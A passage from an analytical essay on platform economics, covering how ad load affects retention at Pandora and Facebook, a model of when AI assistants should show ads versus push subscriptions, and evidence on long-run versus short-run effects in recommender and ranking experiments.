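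The strongest evidence in favour of ads comes from a search engine experiment with 3.3 million American users, which Sahni and Zhang (2020) analysed in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?* Users who saw search ads in less prominent positions used the search engine less than those who saw the usual ads. Sahni and Zhang conclude that, on the whole, users preferred the version with more advertising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the result as higher satisfaction, though it is based on users' behaviour rather than their reported satisfaction.

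Search ads, unlike radio ads, respond to what the user has just asked for. Sahni and Zhang also found that newer websites were more likely to advertise, so ads may help people find sites they would otherwise miss.

However, more searching is not always a good sign. In the app store experiment described earlier, extra ads also led to more searching, probably because people had trouble finding what they wanted. Sahni and Zhang also tested a modest change, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe as a reduction in ad load of about 17%. Their result is compatible with Google's decision to halve its mobile ads, since a few relevant ads can be useful even if many poor ones are not.

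### Paying with attention or money

If people barely react to ads, they may prefer them to a subscription. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues simulated an ad-free version of Facebook with a monthly fee. It earned about as much profit as the current version, but people used it less and benefited less because they were far more sensitive to the fee than to the ads. When simulated users could choose between the two versions, about 17% paid.

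Nobody in the experiment paid for Facebook, so the researchers estimated what people would pay to keep it by multiplying the amount they wanted for giving it up by 0.05, a figure based on earlier research. By this estimate, someone who would want $30 to stop using Facebook for four weeks would pay $1.50 to continue. The comparison between subscriptions and ads depends heavily on the 0.05 multiplier.

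There is some direct evidence that people dislike paying. Goli, Reiley and Zhang cite a study in which a media publisher's website lost 51% of its visits when it started charging. On Facebook, people shown ads spend only 9.4% less time than people shown none. The gap is large, though the services and measures differ.

The amount of advertising people see varies more from person to person than most subscription fees do. In the browser experiment, ads made up about 13% of the Facebook feed on average. Lasting differences between users accounted for two-thirds of the variation. The share was nearly two percentage points lower for users whom the researchers predicted to be more sensitive to ads, so Facebook may already be limiting ads for the users it is most likely to lose.

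### How much use can a platform afford to lose?

Suppose a platform raises its ad load by a fraction a, and use falls by a fraction u as a result. If income per ad stays the same, advertising revenue is multiplied by (1 + a)(1 − u). The platform loses money only if

u > a/(1 + a).

If the platform shows 10% more ads, it breaks even when use falls by 9.1%, and if it shows twice as many, it breaks even when use falls by half.

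Pandora's listeners reacted much less than this. The table uses an elasticity of −0.025 for the short run and −0.075 for the long run. The second row is for one extra ad per hour, and the third is for the highest ad load in the first experiment.

| Increase in ad load | Break-even fall in use | Short-run fall in use | Long-run fall in use | Short-run change in revenue | Long-run change in revenue |
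|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.25% | 0.75% | +9.7% | +9.2% |
| 28% | 21.6% | 0.7% | 2.1% | +26.7% | +25.0% |
| 38% | 27.7% | 1.0% | 2.9% | +37.1% | +34.4% |

A one-month test would have overstated the gain from the highest ad load by almost three percentage points, but it would have correctly shown that more ads bring in more money. The long-run effect is three times the short-run effect, but only about a tenth of the size needed to cancel the gain. In Pandora's second experiment, advertising revenue from the group with the most ads also stayed well above the control group's for the full 18 months.

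A small increase in advertising reduces revenue only if the elasticity is below −1. The estimates for Pandora and Facebook are well above that. At the television estimate of −2.5, a channel would earn more by showing fewer ads.

In the three-item example, the item with the highest immediate reward was not the best choice in the long run because it drove away so many users. At Pandora, extra ads drove away so few that, within the range tested, they raised both immediate reward and long-run revenue, though they reduced engagement. If the straight-line relationship between ads and listening continued indefinitely, revenue would peak at about 26 ads an hour, with listening down by almost half. No group in either experiment heard more than about 6.7 ads an hour, so this is not a serious forecast, but it suggests that something other than listeners' reactions was limiting the number of ads.

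One likely limit is the price of advertising. Each group in the experiments was too small to affect what advertisers paid, but if Pandora played 28% more ads to everyone, it would have to sell them. *Digital Media Mergers* (Katz and Allcott, 2025) reports evidence from a randomised experiment that extra advertising brings diminishing returns. After accounting for the long-run loss of listening, Pandora's change would lose money if income per ad fell by more than 20%. But prices need not fall when demand is growing. Meta's average price per ad rose over the past year even as it showed more ads.

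Ads blindness also reduces income per ad on services that charge advertisers by the click. If all ads earned the same, a platform that halved its number of ads would need to earn twice as much from each remaining ad to break even, unless people used the service more. Google probably needed a much smaller increase, because the ads it removed from mobile search were likely among the least valuable, and users became more willing to click on the rest.

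## Advertising or subscriptions in AI assistants

At Pandora, extra ads drove some listeners away and led others to subscribe. Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT also choose between ad income and subscriptions, but each answer takes a noticeable amount of computing. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models an assistant that decides for each query whether to include an ad.

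### A user with two histories

In each period, a user on the free plan asks one question. The platform answers with or without an ad, and the user either reads the answer or goes elsewhere, perhaps to a rival assistant. Both kinds of answer cost the same to produce, but an answer with an ad earns money if the user reads it.

Zhang and colleagues model each user with two running totals that never fall. *Ad-free experience* rises whenever the user reads an answer without an ad, and *ad exposure* rises whenever they read one with an ad. The chance that the user stays for the next period rises with ad-free experience and falls with ad exposure, and a user who leaves never returns.

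Users subscribe once their ad-free experience reaches a threshold, which rises with the subscription price. Subscribers see no ads and, in the basic version of the model, pay forever. A subscriber who brings in m per period after computing costs is worth m/(1 − g), where g is the discount factor.

The paper is inconsistent about how ads affect subscribing. In the main model, ad exposure lowers the threshold, so people pay sooner to escape the ads, but in one appendix, ad exposure makes them less likely to pay. Pandora's experiments support the main model on this point.

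### When an ad is worth showing

Let R be the income from an ad that the user reads, P the chance that they read it, and k the cost of an answer. Let W be the chance that the user stays, multiplied by their value to the platform if they do, averaged over whether they read the answer. W depends on which answer the platform gives. The two choices are worth

- with an ad: PR − k + gW(ad)
- without an ad: −k + gW(ad-free).

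The cost k cancels, so the platform should show the ad if

PR ≥ g[W(ad-free) − W(ad)].

The right side is the cutoff, the extra future value of an ad-free answer. If the choice of answer affected neither who stays nor who subscribes, as with the captive user, the cutoff would be zero and the platform would put an ad in every answer.

For example, suppose a user will subscribe after one more ad-free answer. Let g = 0.95, let a free answer cost 0.1, and let a subscriber bring in 0.5 per period, making them worth 10. An ad-free answer now is worth −0.1 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.4. If the platform shows an ad first, the user stays with probability 0.9, and the platform can then give the ad-free answer. The cutoff is therefore

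0.95 × 10 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 9.4 = 1.46.

To be worth showing, the ad has to earn almost three times what a subscriber brings in per period. Getting the subscription one period late adds about 0.57 to this cutoff, and the risk of losing the user adds 0.89.

The cutoff is lower for someone further from subscribing. If a user needs ten more ad-free answers, and 5% of free users leave after each one, the cutoff is 0.55. At an ad income of 0.7 per query, the platform would always show ads to anyone who needs eight or more ad-free answers, so those users would never subscribe. In the full model, ad income varies from query to query, so these users would still get some ad-free answers.

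### What moves the cutoff

Higher ad income doesn't change the cutoff in this example, but it makes an ad more likely to exceed it. The table shows, one at a time, the changes that do move the cutoff for the user who is about to subscribe.

| Change | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| None | 1.46 |
| Chance of staying after an ad falls from 90% to 80% | 2.36 |
| Income from a subscriber falls from 0.5 to 0.25 per period | 0.77 |
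| Cost of a free answer rises from 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.63 |
| Discount factor rises from 0.95 to 0.99 | 5.48 |

Cost has an effect even though both answers cost the same, because a user who sees an ad remains on the free plan and will need at least one more free answer. Zhang and colleagues prove the effect of cost, and the result for subscription income, only for users about to subscribe.

They also conclude that stronger rivals push a platform towards ad-free answers. Part of this follows from the model, because fewer people read the ad if they have a better alternative. For the rest, they assume that competition never reduces the future advantage of an ad-free answer. This is plausible for someone about to subscribe, since subscribers in the model no longer consider rivals, but less so for a new user, who might turn to a rival at any of the many queries before subscribing.

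### The simulations

The main simulation follows 500 users for 20 periods under four policies. The best policy comes from dynamic programming, and a greedy one looks only one period ahead. Of the other two, one always shows an ad and the other never does. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 300 users under eight market conditions, running each five times. The table gives average total discounted income in the model's own units.

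| Condition | Best policy | Greedy | Always ads | Never ads | Ad-free share under best policy | Subscribers under best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity to ads | 9.19 | 6.66 | 1.40 | 8.42 | 92% | 260 |
| Low sensitivity to ads | 3.65 | 1.85 | 1.41 | 2.27 | 87% | 217 |
| High ad income | 3.85 | 3.11 | 1.83 | 2.34 | 87% | 130 |
| Low ad income | 7.22 | 5.03 | 0.82 | 7.04 | 92% | 285 |
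| High cost per answer | 5.13 | 3.07 | 1.36 | 3.62 | 64% | 196 |
| Low cost per answer | 8.16 | 6.03 | 1.36 | 7.30 | 93% | 243 |
| Strong rivals | 5.20 | 3.77 | 1.34 | 4.16 | 84% | 196 |
| Weaker rivals | 6.03 | 4.10 | 1.35 | 4.97 | 86% | 223 |

Always showing ads did worst in every condition. The best policy earned 2 to 9 times as much as that, and 3% to 65% more than never showing ads.

Total income was higher when ads earned less, probably mostly because a query's commercial value in the simulation also affects how likely users are to read an ad-free answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to the lower cost of giving up ads, but the policy that never shows ads has no ad income to give up, and its total also rose, from 2.34 to 7.04.

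Also unlike in the theory, the cost of an answer applies only to ad-free answers, so the always-ads total is 1.36 at both costs. Stronger rivals slightly reduced the share of ad-free answers, whereas the theory predicts an increase, but this share is an average over users who are closer to or further from subscribing.

A more serious problem is that the simulated users subscribe so readily. Under the best policy, between 43% and 95% did so within 20 queries. Recon Analytics (2026), a consultancy, surveyed 24,984 Americans who mainly use ChatGPT's free plan. Among those who used it several times a day, 18% said they would never pay, compared with 38% of those who used it a few times a month. If far fewer people subscribe than in the simulation, ad-free answers lose much of their advantage.

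### Why a late switch does not recover the loss

Suppose a platform shows ads on a user's first ten queries and then stops. If 10% of users leave after each ad, 35% remain. Those who stay have had no ad-free experience, so they are as far from subscribing as new users, unless their dislike of ads has lowered the threshold. The ads they saw also continue to make them more likely to leave. Any subscription starts ten periods later, which at g = 0.95 reduces its present value to 60%. Even without the lasting effect of exposure, the platform keeps about 21% of the future value it would have had by starting without ads, in exchange for the ad income from the first ten queries.

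Zhang and colleagues base their claim on the greedy policy, which gave users short runs of ad-free answers and earned 19% to 49% less than the best policy. They did not simulate a platform that switches on a set date. The calculation above supports their claim, but it depends on users never coming back and never forgetting the ads.

### Leaving for good and paying for good

The assumption that users leave permanently seems wrong for AI assistants, which people can easily try again. If users who left in the example had a 50% chance of returning in each later period, the cutoff would fall from 1.46 to 0.66. Low friction therefore favours showing more ads here, just as it favoured investing less in satisfaction in the model of Calvano and colleagues.

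Assuming that subscriptions are permanent has a similar effect. If 5% of subscribers cancelled for good each period, a subscriber would be worth 5.13 instead of 10, and the cutoff would be 0.79. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues let subscribers cancel and return to the free plan. They argue that a cutoff rule is still optimal, but they do not rerun the simulations to find the new cutoff.

They chose the simulations' parameters rather than estimating them from real users. They explain how a company could learn the parameters from its records if it sometimes varied the ads at random, but their guarantee for this method is too loose to be much use. With g = 0.95 and an error of one percentage point in the chance of staying, the guarantee limits the loss to 152 times the largest possible income per period, yet no user can be worth more than 20 times that income.

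The model also omits a drawback of improving the free plan, which is that a better free plan gives subscribers a reason to downgrade and so limits what the platform can charge. Under the model's best policy, most free answers have no ads, and reading them makes people more willing to pay for a plan whose main benefit is having no ads. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) includes the drawback by letting the platform choose the quality, advertising and price of each plan together.

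In the model, ads can also pay for a useful service for people who would otherwise get none. But the mid-priced plans with some ads get worse, which lets the platform charge more for an ad-free plan that has not improved. When computing gets cheaper, the platform may show some users fewer ads and still earn more total ad revenue, because better answers make the remaining ads more valuable.

### What the companies do

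OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adults see them on the free plan and on Go, while Plus, Pro and the business and education plans have none. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI priced Go at $8 a month and said that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts trust ahead of revenue.

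Go does not fit the model of Zhang and colleagues, since its subscribers pay and still see ads. Heavy users in Recon Analytics' survey would pay $11.80 a month on average and casual users $4.92, and Go's price is between the two.

Google put ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and extended them to eleven more countries by that December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). As of February 2026, Google had no plans for ads in its Gemini assistant, according to Rumage's *Ads Are Coming to ChatGPT. What Does That Mean for Users?* (2026). *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) lists companies' official positions as of May 2026, when Microsoft sold ads that were separate from its assistant's answers and Anthropic had committed to keeping Claude free of ads.

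ChatGPT's ads vary from query to query, as they would under the cutoff rule. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), OpenAI uses a language model to interpret the conversation and then runs an auction among advertisers. *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports how often American desktop users saw the ads. OpenAI keeps ads out of conversations about health or politics, however much they might earn there. In February, it said it matched ads to the current topic, past chats and past responses to ads, but did not mention how close a user was to subscribing.

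OpenAI's advertising income has grown quickly. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the annual rate at $1 billion at the end of August. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that ads were available in 89 countries and that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. By early December, the rate was $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion rate followed Cyber Monday, a peak for online shopping, and may not last.

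Ad revenue of $3 billion a year is about $2.50 per weekly user, while a Go subscription costs $96 a year. Ignoring computing costs and any effect on who stays, showing a user no ads for a year would break even if it raised their chance of subscribing to Go for a year by 2.6 percentage points. The break-even point is probably higher, because the $2.50 average includes people who see no ads.

Ad prices may also fall. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, calculated that advertisers would need to pay about $0.26 per click on a ChatGPT ad to match Google's rate of return, but one account paid $1.72. If advertisers insist on similar returns, fewer ads will meet the cutoff.

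### Do ads make people use assistants less?

In March, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said users dismissed few ads. In August, it said its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had remained strong. It gave no figures either time and did not say whether people who saw ads came back less often. ChatGPT's total number of users has kept growing, but that number includes people on plans without ads and depends on many other things. Any effect of the ads also may not have fully appeared yet. At Pandora, the full effect on listening took 12 to 15 months to appear, and ChatGPT has had ads for only ten months.

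Outside research is limited. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) reports that an experiment with roughly 230 people found no significant overall effect of ads on how much they engaged with searches in an AI service. Short ads annoyed people more than long ones and reduced their engagement. An experiment of this size could easily miss an effect of a few per cent, which is about what the tests at Pandora and Facebook found.

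Ads might also make an assistant less useful without driving anyone away. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users in which 27% said ads would make them less willing to use personalisation. They also cite an experiment in which labelling a product as advertised reduced trust in the AI, even when users had asked for that product.

An assistant's maker could measure how ads affect use by showing no ads to a random group of users. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, runs such tests, according to *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025). It uses the results to predict how much particular types of ads reduce each person's use of the app, and updates these predictions weekly for hundreds of millions of people. Zhang and colleagues' model requires a similar estimate for each user.

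## When better content loses use at first and gains it later

In the advertising experiments, the effect changed in size over time but not in direction. Extra ads made Pandora's listeners use the service slightly less in the first month and less still after a year. When a company changes its content or notifications, the effect sometimes reverses. In a few published cases, improving quality reduced use for weeks or months and then increased it, or lowering quality did the opposite. A short test of these changes could have led a company to the wrong decision.

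### Clickbait on Facebook and tabloid videos on YouTube

Most large platforms rank items partly by *quality signals*, which give an item the same score for every user. Such a signal might identify clickbait, spam or copied material.

Facebook tested its quality signals by removing some of them for a random group of users, called the "minimal integrity holdout". Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month, this group was more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, the group was less active, but Cunningham and colleagues do not say by how much, and the effect could have changed direction at any point in between. The signals against clickbait and "ads farms" made the most difference.

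YouTube made the opposite change, lowering the scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. In a later blog post about its recommendations, YouTube mentions only the gain, which it puts at 0.5% over two and a half months.

Facebook made much larger changes in late 2017, mainly by showing fewer viral videos. Fortune (2018) reported that people were spending about 50 million fewer hours a day on Facebook after the changes. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, predicted that the company would be stronger in the long term. Facebook's later growth can't show whether he was right, because too many other things affected it.

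### Why the effect can change direction

A user's total activity is the number of visits multiplied by the average activity per visit. A misleading headline adds a click to today's visit, but any loss of later visits takes much longer to appear.

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its final size. Suppose that removing quality signals immediately raises activity per visit by u per cent and eventually lowers the number of visits by L per cent. After t months, the overall effect is roughly

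u − L(1 − 0.5ᵗ).

With u = 0.9 and L = 1.0, activity is up 0.4% after one month, back to normal after 3.3 months and down 0.1% in the long run. The early gain turns into a loss only if L is larger than u. Otherwise it shrinks but never disappears.

I chose these numbers to match Facebook's first month. With the signs reversed, they give a fall of 0.5% after three weeks and almost no difference after three months, which is also close to YouTube's results.

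Almost any company would benefit from such a demotion despite the early loss. If income rises and falls with activity, the monthly effects add up to a net gain when the company's discount factor is above about 0.95 a month. A company with a lower discount factor would value income a year away at little more than half of today's. The greater risk is that a team stops the test after two weeks, when only the loss is visible.

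This explanation holds only if low-quality items attract more item engagement than better ones. Many of the platform staff who contributed to Cunningham and colleagues' paper had found this, especially for political and health content and for posts that people share. A 2020 Facebook analysis found that users rated the most widely seen posts "bad for the world" more often than the average post. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike those posts.

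YouTube, by contrast, says it has seen no evidence that "borderline" videos on its site, such as those promoting conspiracy theories, are more engaging on average. It also says its surveys suggest that most viewers do not want them.

The relationship between quality and engagement is hard to measure because platforms mostly have data on the items they chose to show. If a feed ranks posts by both quality and predicted engagement, a post that scores low on one gets in only if it scores high on the other. Quality and engagement would then seem to conflict among the posts users see, even if they were unrelated in the full collection.

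### Fewer notifications

A notification can bring people back to an app even when it is about something they don't care about. Facebook tried sending only relevant notifications and followed the results for more than a year. Sigerson and colleagues report that time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year, though they give no figures. This is probably because people learn to ignore an app that keeps alerting them to trivial things, as Google's users learned to ignore poor ads.

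Meta (2022) describes a related change at Instagram. A model that predicts clicks will favour notifications to people who would have opened the app anyway. Instagram instead estimated how much difference each notification would make and sent only those with a large effect. It sent substantially fewer notifications than under the click model, and engagement did not decline.

Extra prompts do not always backfire. When Pinterest tested badges, the small markers that draw attention to an app's icon, the number of daily users rose by 7% soon after the test began. The gain later shrank to 2.5%.

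### Bing's deliberately worse results

The most detailed evidence on how users react to poor quality comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, Song, Shi and Fu (2013) describe a 47-day experiment with 2.2 million American users in early 2011. Half of them got results from an older, less accurate ranking program. For the query "yahoo email", for example, it put Yahoo's homepage first, followed by two pages of little relevance.

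On the first day, users with the worse results typed 3.66 different queries per session, compared with 3.57 in the control group, because they had to rephrase their searches. They also started more sessions than the control group for the first three days, then fewer. The early rise may have been chance, since the difference became statistically significant only after almost two weeks, when it was already negative.

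Over the whole experiment, people with the worse results used Bing on an average of 4.500 days, 0.3% fewer than the control group's 4.515. The time between a user's first and last search was about 11 days in both groups. The people with worse results therefore searched less often, but there was no sign that more of them gave up on Bing.

The average effect was small partly because many users never saw a noticeably worse page. The old program often left the top three results unchanged, and most people don't look past those. Song and colleagues therefore identified about 450 queries for which the old program gave much worse results, and followed about 5,000 users in each group who first typed one of these queries after the third week.

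These users' number of sessions fell by about 5% within a few days of the first bad result, and at its lowest was 20% below the control group's. They typed more queries for about a week, then fewer. The share of their searches that were *navigational*, such as typing "facebook" to reach Facebook, rose from about 40% to as much as 64%. They still used Bing for easy tasks, but they seem to have stopped trusting it with harder ones.

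A team that wanted to maximise queries would have preferred the worse program in the first week. The number of past sessions was also a poor predictor of whether a regular user would search more or less in the following week. When Song and colleagues used sessions alone, their predictions were about as accurate as chance. A model that also used clicks and unsuccessful queries was right 72% of the time.

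### When two measures move in opposite directions

YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time is a different kind of case, because views fell and watch time rose from the start, and neither is known to have changed direction later. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) reports that YouTube made the switch on 15 March 2012 and views fell by about 20% in one day. Just as many people visited the site as before, and watch time rose. YouTube said in a blog post at the time that the rise was immediate.

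YouTube also reported higher retention in the long run, according to Cunningham and colleagues. This evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment would provide, because the whole site changed at once and YouTube was growing anyway. But a site-wide change can have effects that a small test would miss. Some people had been making a living from misleading videos, and one told YouTube he would have to go back to work. In a test where only 1% of viewers get a new ranking, creators have little reason to change what they make.

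Better results can also reduce later use. *Higher Precision Is Not Always Better* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studied a shopping site that made its search results more precise. An earlier version, *Exploitation and Exploration* (2021), identifies the site as Taobao and the product as rubbish bins. On 17 April 2019, Taobao split its bin category into ordinary bins and "smart" bins, whose lids open automatically. People searching for a smart bin then got more listings for smart bins and fewer for ordinary ones.

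Zhou and colleagues compared these shoppers with people searching for robot vacuum cleaners, a category that had not changed. Relative to that group, the click-through rate for smart bins rose by 37.3%, the purchase rate by about 36% and the value of sales by 64.4%. Sellers listed many more smart bins over the next six months, which may explain some of these gains.

In the week after the change, people who usually browsed for a long time made 5.5% fewer searches, spent 4.1% less time on Taobao and spent 2.2% less money on related products, such as mops and bin bags. People who usually shopped with a definite goal used the site slightly more, but their increases were much smaller than the decreases among people who browsed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that very precise results take away the fun of exploring and the unplanned purchases that come with it.

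The study followed later use for only a week, and Taobao did not assign shoppers at random. Fewer searches could also mean that people found a bin sooner, which would be good for them. It is also unclear whether Taobao lost money. Assuming the rise in sales and the fall in related spending applied to the same shoppers, the loss would outweigh the gain only if those shoppers had previously spent about 29 times as much on related products as on smart bins.

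Another search improvement did better in a randomised experiment. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Platform Information Provision and Consumer Search*, tested a tool that suggested searches to online shoppers. It had no immediate effect on orders or spending, but both eventually rose, especially for products that were not already top sellers. Shoppers searched more effectively, partly because they learned to do so without the suggestions, but they did not become more active.

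### Ranked and chronological feeds

In the experiments that Cunningham and colleagues collected, people used feeds much less when the newest posts came first, which is the usual alternative to ranking by predicted item engagement. These cases therefore don't necessarily mean that platforms should stop ranking by predicted engagement.

| Experiment with a chronological or nearly chronological feed | Change in use compared with the ranked feed |
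|---|---|
| Facebook, ten days | Time spent down 3% and still falling |
| Facebook, three months in 2020 | Time spent down 20% on average |
| Instagram, three months in 2020 | Time spent down 10% on average |
| Twitter, long-term group that began in 2016 | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |

Several other platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they had kept groups of users on chronological feeds, and that these users' retention and time spent stayed substantially lower for months or years. These platforms saw no late recovery like the one YouTube saw after it demoted tabloid videos.

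However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of predicted engagement, because the ranked feeds also used quality signals. On Facebook, the chronological feed increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70%, so some of the drop in use may have come from worse content. The results are consistent with the minimal integrity holdout, in which users kept a ranked feed but lost some of its quality signals. Ranking by predicted engagement retains more users than chronological order, and adding quality signals can retain even more.

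The experiments also measured only how people responded as viewers. According to Gizmodo, a Facebook employee wrote in an internal presentation from May 2018 that use dropped immediately wherever the company turned ranking off. But the employee also argued that ranking discourages people from sharing personal news. If so, ranking could gradually make everyone's feed less interesting, including the feeds of people in the chronological group, and comparing the groups would not reveal this decline.

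A chronological feed can even bring in more money at first. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) describes a February 2018 test in which Facebook turned off almost all ranking for 0.05% of users. These users engaged much less and hid 50% more posts, but Facebook earned more from them as they scrolled. The same conflict appears in the three-item example, where the choice that earned the most immediately was worse at keeping users.

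### How often effects change direction

Sigerson and colleagues' paper came out of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them did not think *sign reversals*, in which short-run and long-run effects have opposite signs, were a common problem. They thought the published literature exaggerates how often reversals happen because surprising results are more interesting. They named three exceptions: changes to content quality or relevance, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing tests in which the time between booking and travel distorts the early results.

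Researchers at Microsoft could not find one experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the other direction. This standard is demanding because an experiment must be large enough to detect both effects. Bing's early rise in sessions would probably not meet it. At YouTube, more varied recommendations on the home page increased the number of daily viewers, and the gain grew over more than four months.

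The largest public comparison comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 200 tests of personalisation algorithms, covering 1,098 versions. They used the first 14 days of each test to predict the average effect over 63 days. Launch decisions based on these predictions matched those based on the full 63 days of data about 95% of the time. Using the predictions would never have led Netflix to launch a version that was significantly harmful over the 63 days.

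The 95% agreement overstates how well the two-week method works, because most versions had no clear effect. The method found only 65% of the versions that deserved a launch at two months, and 79% of the versions it recommended deserved one. Together, the three figures imply that only about one version in ten deserved a launch, so a rule of never launching anything would have agreed with the two-month decision about 90% of the time.

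The 63-day average also includes the 14 days used to predict it, which makes agreement more likely. And two months may be too short to show a reversal. In the illustration based on Facebook's holdout, activity would still be above normal after 63 days.

Longer tests are rare. Sigerson and colleagues estimate that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users each run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. A survey of 13 organisations found that most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. Sigerson and colleagues identified at least seven platforms that run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer.

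The existing long tests are not a random sample. Teams usually end ordinary tests early if the effects are very large, and they are especially quick to stop tests that look bad. A change that sharply reduces use in its first two weeks therefore rarely runs long enough to show a recovery. Companies usually launch changes that increase use, and they won't see a later loss unless they keep a comparison group. They also tend to reserve long tests for their most important features. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say that systematic public evidence is scarce.

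Publication may therefore make reversals look more common than they are, while companies' testing habits hide some that would have happened. The published examples are also few and overlap heavily. Three of the six that Sigerson and colleagues list rely on the earlier paper by Cunningham and colleagues, and the two papers share several authors.

Reversals could be common among changes to quality even if they are rare overall. Suppose a platform runs 10,000 tests a year, 200 of which change quality signals, and half of those reverse. Only 1% of all its tests would reverse, but the team working on quality would get the wrong answer from half of its short tests.

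## How platforms train and test recommenders for long-term use

To maximise retention, a platform has to turn it into a signal a ranking program can learn from, then check within a few weeks whether the new program works. According to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026), this is hard for the image-sharing site Pinterest because return visits are sparse, come late, and are each only partly due to any particular recommendation.

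*Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* uses records from the Chinese shopping site JD.com, where shoppers browsed about 13 items per session and came back after about five days. The site therefore had only about one return visit to learn from for every 13 items, and any or none of those items could have been the reason for it.

### Rewarding return visits directly

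Reinforcement learning trains a program to maximise the total reward from a series of actions instead of the reward from the next one. The JD.com paper, published in 2019, applied it to a shopping feed with a system called FeedRec. The reward at each step is

clicks + 0.005 × scrolls + 0.005 × β/v,

where v is the time between visits and β is a constant. FeedRec estimates the reward from showing an item now plus the discounted rewards from everything after it, and shows the item with the highest total.

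Dividing by v gives the system much more credit for bringing back a frequent visitor a day sooner than for doing the same with an occasional one. Shortening a gap from two days to one adds 0.5β, about 45 times the 0.011β added by shortening it from ten days to nine.

Learning by trial and error on real shoppers would have annoyed them, so the researchers trained FeedRec using 15 days of past records and a program that simulated shoppers. They tested it on records from the next two days, giving more weight to sessions that resembled what FeedRec would have shown. If FeedRec would show an item with probability 0.4 and the old system had shown it with probability 0.1, the item got a weight of 4. These weights multiply over a session and can become huge, so the researchers capped them at 5, which makes the estimates steadier but biases them.

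By this method, FeedRec got 4.0 clicks per session and brought shoppers back after 3.9 days. The best figures for rival recommenders were 2.6 clicks and 5.7 days. A version rewarded only for quick returns got more clicks than one rewarded only for clicks (3.7 against 2.6). But the researchers didn't test FeedRec on live shoppers, and 17 days of records can't show whether people would have kept coming back for months.

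### Predicting which actions lead to a return

Pinterest looks for user actions that predict a later visit. Its users save images, called Pins, to personal boards. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) trained the ranking model to predict the probability that a user would save a Pin and then go back to it. They added this probability to the ranking score, with 1.27 times the weight of an ordinary save.

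A Pin counted as revisited if the user saw it again on their boards the same day or opened it there within a week. Users saw about 26% of saved Pins again the same day and opened 9% within a week. Roughly three-quarters or more of the revisits in the training data were therefore same-day views, which may not have involved a new visit to Pinterest.

In a two-month randomised test with about 12 million people in each group, the new ranking system still raised the number of active users by 0.1%, total time spent by 0.4%, saves by 0.9% and reopened Pins by 1.2%. The test shows that the system brought more people back, but not that they came back because they revisited Pins, since they also saved more. Jiang and colleagues found that people who reopened a Pin sooner were active on more days in the following month, but warn that very active people may simply reopen Pins sooner.

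Wang and colleagues searched more widely for useful signals. Among people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, they looked for behaviour that came before a lasting increase to at least three days a week. Only about 4% of these people made that change. Given one person who did and one who didn't, the resulting model identified them correctly 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

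Some signals were misleading until the researchers accounted for how many Pins people had seen. Clicking on many Pins seemed to predict more use later, but the relationship became negative once they measured clicks per Pin seen, relative to the person's recent habits. Saving Pins and exploring from one Pin to related ones still predicted more use later.

Wang and colleagues argue for rewarding saves and other deep actions because these go with longer sessions, which go with quicker returns, which in turn go with retention. After opening and saving a Pin on the home feed, people viewed another 7.8 pages on average, compared with 4.5 for people who were merely on the home feed. People whose sessions lasted more than five minutes typically came back about two hours sooner than those with shorter sessions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is observational. Someone with a free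 evening may save more, stay longer and return sooner whatever Pinterest shows them.

Pinterest's system rewards a recommendation for saves and similar actions later in the same session. It also penalises Pins that people open and quickly abandon, and favours Pins that get a response despite being outside a person's usual interests. Pinterest sets the weights to improve retention while keeping immediate engagement steady. In tests on the home feed, the reward for deeper sessions increased weekly active users by 0.1%.

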